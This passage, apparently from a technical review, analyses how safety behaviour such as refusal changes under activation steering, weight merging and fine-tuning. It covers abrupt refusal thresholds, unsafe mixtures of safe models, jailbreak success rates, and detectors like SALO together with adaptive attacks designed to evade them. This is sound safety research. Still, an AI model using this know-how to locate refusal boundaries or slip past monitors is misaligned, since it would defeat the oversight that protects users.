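- More of a control gives more of the effect.
- A point between two safe points is safe.
- A model that withstands random changes also withstands changes that someone chose in order to break it.

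### Small changes and small effects

Continuity guarantees that a small enough change in the control has a small effect, but the change may have to be as small as a thousandth of the control's range. So a developer also needs a limit on the slope. If the probability of a behavior never rises faster than 2 per unit of path, a step of 0.01 raises it by at most 2 percentage points. On the logistic curve with k = 100, a step of the same size centered on the midpoint raises it by about 24 points.

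Mixing the weights of two models can change behavior smoothly or abruptly. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that style changed smoothly between two models, while Lan and colleagues found that most of the gain on one math test came between mixing weights of 0.60 and 0.63. How a developer builds the control may matter as much as the models do. *M2A* (2026) adds reasoning ability to an agent, a model that acts through tools, by merging in part of a reasoning model's weights. Performance on a software benchmark stayed high over a wide range of merge strengths. With standard merging methods, reasoning length changed nonlinearly and could collapse abruptly.

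### Why a plateau cuts both ways

Small disturbances barely change behavior on a plateau, but this also makes it hard to tell how near the boundary is. The table shows the refusal rate at three distances from the midpoint of a gradual curve and a steep one.

| Distance from the midpoint | Refusal rate, k = 10 | Refusal rate, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 99.995% |
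| 0.05 | 62% | 99.3% |

On the gradual curve, a developer who moves toward the boundary sees refusals become less frequent. On the steep curve, the model fails about once in 22,000 replies at 0.1 from the boundary and once in 150 at 0.05, so a test with 50 replies would probably show no failures at either distance.

The log-odds would show the difference here, because it falls steadily from 10 to 5 between those two points. But if the layers absorb small changes, as they seem to in the plateau experiments, the log-odds is also flat and gives little warning. The developer then has to move the control until the behavior changes and measure how far it moved.

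*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) found a similar problem in fine-tuning. It compares unmodified models with specially built versions it calls dissociated. Before any training on harmful examples, the dissociated versions complied with 0% to 7% of harmful requests, depending on the setting, and the unmodified models with 2% to 18%. The researchers then trained both on such examples and recorded the first checkpoint at which compliance reached 80%.

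| Average training steps to 80% compliance | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| Dissociated | 13.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The models that looked safer at the start failed sooner. The researchers checked only every five steps, so a value of 5.0 means the model had failed by the first check.

### Why a threshold moves between contexts

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, so the steering strength at which a behavior takes over depends on the prompt. With the invented constants from the section on mathematical models, this threshold is 4 − √N, where N is the number of examples, so it falls from 4 with no examples to 0 with 16.

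Suppose a developer suppresses the behavior with a steering strength of −1. With four examples in the prompt, the behavior has a 5% probability, and the setting passes a safety test. With 64 examples, the probability rises to 95% because the longer prompt has moved the threshold past the unchanged setting. Task difficulty can have a similar effect, as it did on the math tests Lan and colleagues used.

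A steering threshold also can't be converted directly into a prompt threshold. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost always produces activations that no real prompt can produce. Prompts are discrete, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost any point in that space differs from all of them, however close it is. The result only rules out an exact match, so a real prompt could still produce an activation on the same side of the boundary.

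### More of a control and more of the effect

A monotone control needs a slope of zero or more at every setting in use, and for every prompt rather than just on average.

Some studies do report monotone effects. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes "stable, monotonic behavioral shifts" under steering in five Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged the weights of models that no longer refused into Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at five strengths. The share of harmful requests they answered rose steadily with merging strength, to 61% for the Qwen model and 54% for the Llama model.

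*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviors, including personality traits and writing styles, and found that their expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports that for three of its four behaviors, the ordinary steering vector had the wrong sign at most layers.

The monotone results are compatible with the inverted U if they come from its rising side. A developer would then have to find the peak separately for each behavior.

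A control should also work in reverse. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* notes that adding a direction should produce the behavior and removing it should suppress the behavior. The two effects need separate tests because, if refusal has several causes in a model, strengthening one may be enough to make it refuse, while removing that one may leave the others working.

Even a monotone control can have a best setting in the middle, because the developer may care about something other than its direct effect. In *M2A*, raising the merge strength makes the agent reason more. The agent reasons poorly if the strength is too low, but if it is too high, the agent delays acting and may run out of context.

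### Points between two safe points

This assumption requires the safe settings on a path to form one unbroken stretch. It holds for every pair of safe points only if the safe region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a simple counterexample using an image generator, where part of the image must match one of two reference windows. Either window is allowed, but a blend of the two matches neither. Language model merges can fail in a similar way. Lee and colleagues averaged a math specialist and a coding specialist, and the resulting model could do neither task. That model lost ability rather than safety, and there is less direct evidence of an unsafe language model between two safe ones.

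*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) claims that a merge between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". It tests mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level and stayed there. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

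These results fit the claim but don't establish it for every kind of harm. To give a harmful reply, a model must be both willing to comply and able to give useful help, and its willingness and ability may change at different points on the path. The following numbers are invented and assume that willingness and ability are independent.

| | Base model | Mixture | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
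| Complies with a harmful request | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Gives useful help when it complies | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Gives useful harmful help | 18% | 48% | 4.5% |

Each ingredient row changes in only one direction, yet the mixture is the most dangerous of the three. The hazardous knowledge test wouldn't detect this because its multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model follows instructions. A better test would give each mixture harmful requests and check how useful the replies are.

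According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), successful interpolation between two models depends on both the loss along the path and how far the models share internal mechanisms.

### Random changes and chosen changes

A model that withstands random changes may still fail under chosen ones, because models are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In the safety basin experiments, chat models kept refusing after large random changes to their weights but stopped after much smaller changes in particular directions.

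Activation space has the same problem. The largest ratio between the highest and lowest curvature in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* was 3,727. Suppose that one direction out of 4,096 has a curvature of 3,727 and all the others have a curvature of 1. The average curvature along a random direction is then

(3,727 + 4,095) / 4,096 ≈ 1.9

If the damage is half the curvature times the distance squared, a random change has to be about 44 times as long as a change along the sharp direction to do the same damage.

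A similar gap appears with prompts. A fixed list of harmful requests, though not random, isn't chosen to break a particular model. On 400 such requests, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 20% and Llama-3.1-8B to 17%. They then ran an automated attack on 50 of the requests, adapting the prompts to each model. Qwen's rate on these rose from 24% to 48%, while Llama's rose from 20% to 22%. The average increase, including versions merged with other skills, was about 20 percentage points for Qwen and 3 for Llama.

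With 50 requests, one reply changes the rate by 2 points, so each figure is imprecise. But a different attack also succeeded far more often against Qwen. The difference existed before merging, so a merged model can inherit a weakness that the fixed list doesn't reveal.

### Finding a narrow jump

Suppose the probability of a behavior rises from 10% to 90% between t = 0.62 and t = 0.65, and a developer tests it at intervals of 0.1. The probability is 0.6% at t = 0.6 and over 99.9% at t = 0.7, so the jump appears only as a difference between these two points. A straight line between them gives 50% at t = 0.65, but the true value is 90%.

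Bisection is an efficient way to find where the change happens. The developer tests the middle of the interval, then keeps the half whose ends lie on opposite sides of 50%.

| Point tested | Probability of the behavior | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 90% | 0.6 to 0.65 |
| 0.625 | 19% | 0.625 to 0.65 |
| 0.6375 | 59% | 0.625 to 0.6375 |
| 0.63125 | 37% | 0.63125 to 0.6375 |
| 0.634375 | 48% | 0.634375 to 0.6375 |

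Five halvings reduce the interval from 0.1 to about 0.003. Evenly spaced tests would need 31 new points. The table also gives a rough idea of the transition's width, because the probability rises from 19% at 0.625 to 90% at 0.65.

Random variation limits the precision. Near the midpoint, a rate from 20 replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the developer can't tell 48% from 50%. Doing so reliably would take about 1,900 replies. But mistakes are most likely close to the crossing, where they change the estimate least.

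If the behavior changes three times between two points, bisection finds one of the changes and gives no sign of the others. If the behavior flips and then flips back, it is the same at both ends, so the developer has no reason to search between them. For example, a model that is unsafe only between t = 0.32 and t = 0.37 would pass at both 0.3 and 0.4. A grid of test points is certain to catch an unsafe stretch only if the points are no farther apart than the width of the stretch.

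Some curves turn more than once. *BUMP* (2026) interpolated between pairs of small image classifiers after aligning their internal units. Accuracy was higher near each end of the path than at that end itself, and it dipped in between. Bisection is reliable only for a monotone control, so a developer should first scan the whole range at a spacing fine enough for the risk, preferably measuring log-odds, and then bisect wherever two neighboring points differ.

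### Steering to a target level

Measuring each activation before steering it can reduce the dependence on an exact steering strength. Finlayson and colleagues used a strength that adapts to basins. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule based on how far an activation already points in the desired direction.

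To find a direction for honesty, they had the model give honest and dishonest replies in 50 scenarios and trained a linear classifier to separate the activations. Let u be the classifier's direction with length 1, and let ρ = u·x be the level of honesty in activation x. The classifier also gives a threshold m. If ρ is at or above m, the method leaves the activation alone. Otherwise, it applies

x → x + (g − ρ)u

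This moves the activation to the target level g, which is the average level in honest replies plus an adjustable margin. A second version, mirroring, reflects the activation across the threshold:

x → x + 2α(m − ρ)u

With α = 1, the activation ends up as far above the threshold as it started below it.

In this invented example, the threshold is 0 and the target is 2.

| Level before steering | Fixed addition of 2 | Target level | Mirroring, α = 1 |
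|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The fixed addition is too weak for the first activation and pushes the third further even though it needed no correction. The other two rules avoid both problems, but steering to a target creates a true jump at the threshold, since it moves an activation at −0.01 to 2 and leaves one at 0.01 where it is. Mirroring has no jump, but it leaves activations that started near the threshold only just above it.

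On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, steering to a target raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirroring raised it to 75.5%. The honesty direction from this model also worked on a version that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Steering to a target raised that version's score from 46.2% to 79.4%, and mirroring raised it to 74.6%.

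These comparisons are with no steering, so they don't show that the new rules work better than a fixed addition. The evidence for that comes from other tests, in which Herbster and colleagues gave the models system prompts that told them to deceive users or dismiss their feelings. At its best setting, the fixed addition restored honesty and compassion about as well as the new rules. But its performance fell sharply with small changes in strength or layer, while the new rules worked over a wider range. The fixed addition also reduced scores on general ability tests and made long conversations more repetitive.

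Steering Llama to an honesty target also reduced its general abilities. Many activations from ordinary prompts lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the method moved them to the target unnecessarily. The threshold came from conversations about admitting mistakes and didn't transfer well to other text. Mirroring did less damage, as one would expect if many of these activations lay only slightly below the threshold.

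*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses a PID controller, a method from engineering, to compute steering vectors from layer to layer. This controller responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Feedback can generally correct a steering strength that is too low or too high, but only if changing the strength moves the behavior in the expected direction. If steering harder reduces the behavior on some prompt, a controller that responds to a shortfall by steering harder will make the shortfall worse.

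### Detecting jailbreaks from the path of refusal signals

A monitor can look for signs of refusal before the model settles on an answer. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) located these signs with matched pairs of prompts, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one and checked whether the model refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It weakened at later tokens and partly returned at the last one.

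Such a signal can survive a jailbreak because each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Text that comes after a request therefore can't change the model's activations for the request itself. This reasoning doesn't cover attacks that reword the whole request, so the evidence that the signal survives those is experimental.

Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, scans the activations from a range of layers at every token. Its filters each cover three layers and two, three or five tokens, and it bases its score on each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which resemble harmful ones.

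Each cell below gives the detection rate of a simpler linear probe first and SALO's second.

| Kind of input | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 99.0% / 99.0% | 98.7% / 99.0% | 93.4% / 98.3% |
| Jailbreaks that force the start of the reply | 96.5% / 99.4% | 68.1% / 99.4% | 87.3% / 98.8% |
| Jailbreaks that add optimized text | 82.9% / 88.3% | 71.0% / 96.5% | 64.2% / 85.4% |
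| Jailbreaks in natural language | 99.2% / 98.8% | 32.0% / 98.8% | 98.8% / 100.0% |

SALO's main advantage is consistency. The probe did about as well in some tests but missed most natural-language jailbreaks on Mistral. (The paper's text gives SALO's lead on Mistral as up to 75% for optimized text, but its figures give 25.5 points.) SALO needs to use the strongest response. When the researchers averaged the responses instead, detection of natural-language jailbreaks on Llama fell from 100% to zero, which suggests that the signal occupies only a few positions.

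Other work also finds useful signals before the last layer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma by how the model's uncertainty changed from token to token, and the signal was stronger in middle layers than in the last one. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that the most informative layers vary between models and even between prompts, so its method follows the signal through all layers. This variation could be a problem for SALO, which reads a fixed range of layers. Hu and colleagues found that moderate changes to the range made little difference, but they don't know whether the range would suit models with 70 billion parameters or more.

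Hu and colleagues also tested SALO against an attack designed to evade it, which matters because a defense can detect existing attacks and still miss tailored ones. SALO detected 84.3% of the attempts, and only 7% produced harmful replies. Many of the prompts that evaded detection had lost their harmful meaning. The test used a subset of requests and an attack that prioritized evasion over getting a harmful reply, so other attacks might do better. SALO also depends on the model recognizing that a request is harmful, and they recommend combining it with other filters.

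False alarms may be the larger practical obstacle. If 100 of 100,000 requests are jailbreaks, a detector that catches 98 of them with a false positive rate of 10% also flags 9,990 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The false positive rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, because XSTest is deliberately difficult. At 0.1%, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all its alarms would be real. A developer would therefore have to measure the false positive rate on the service's own traffic before choosing a threshold.
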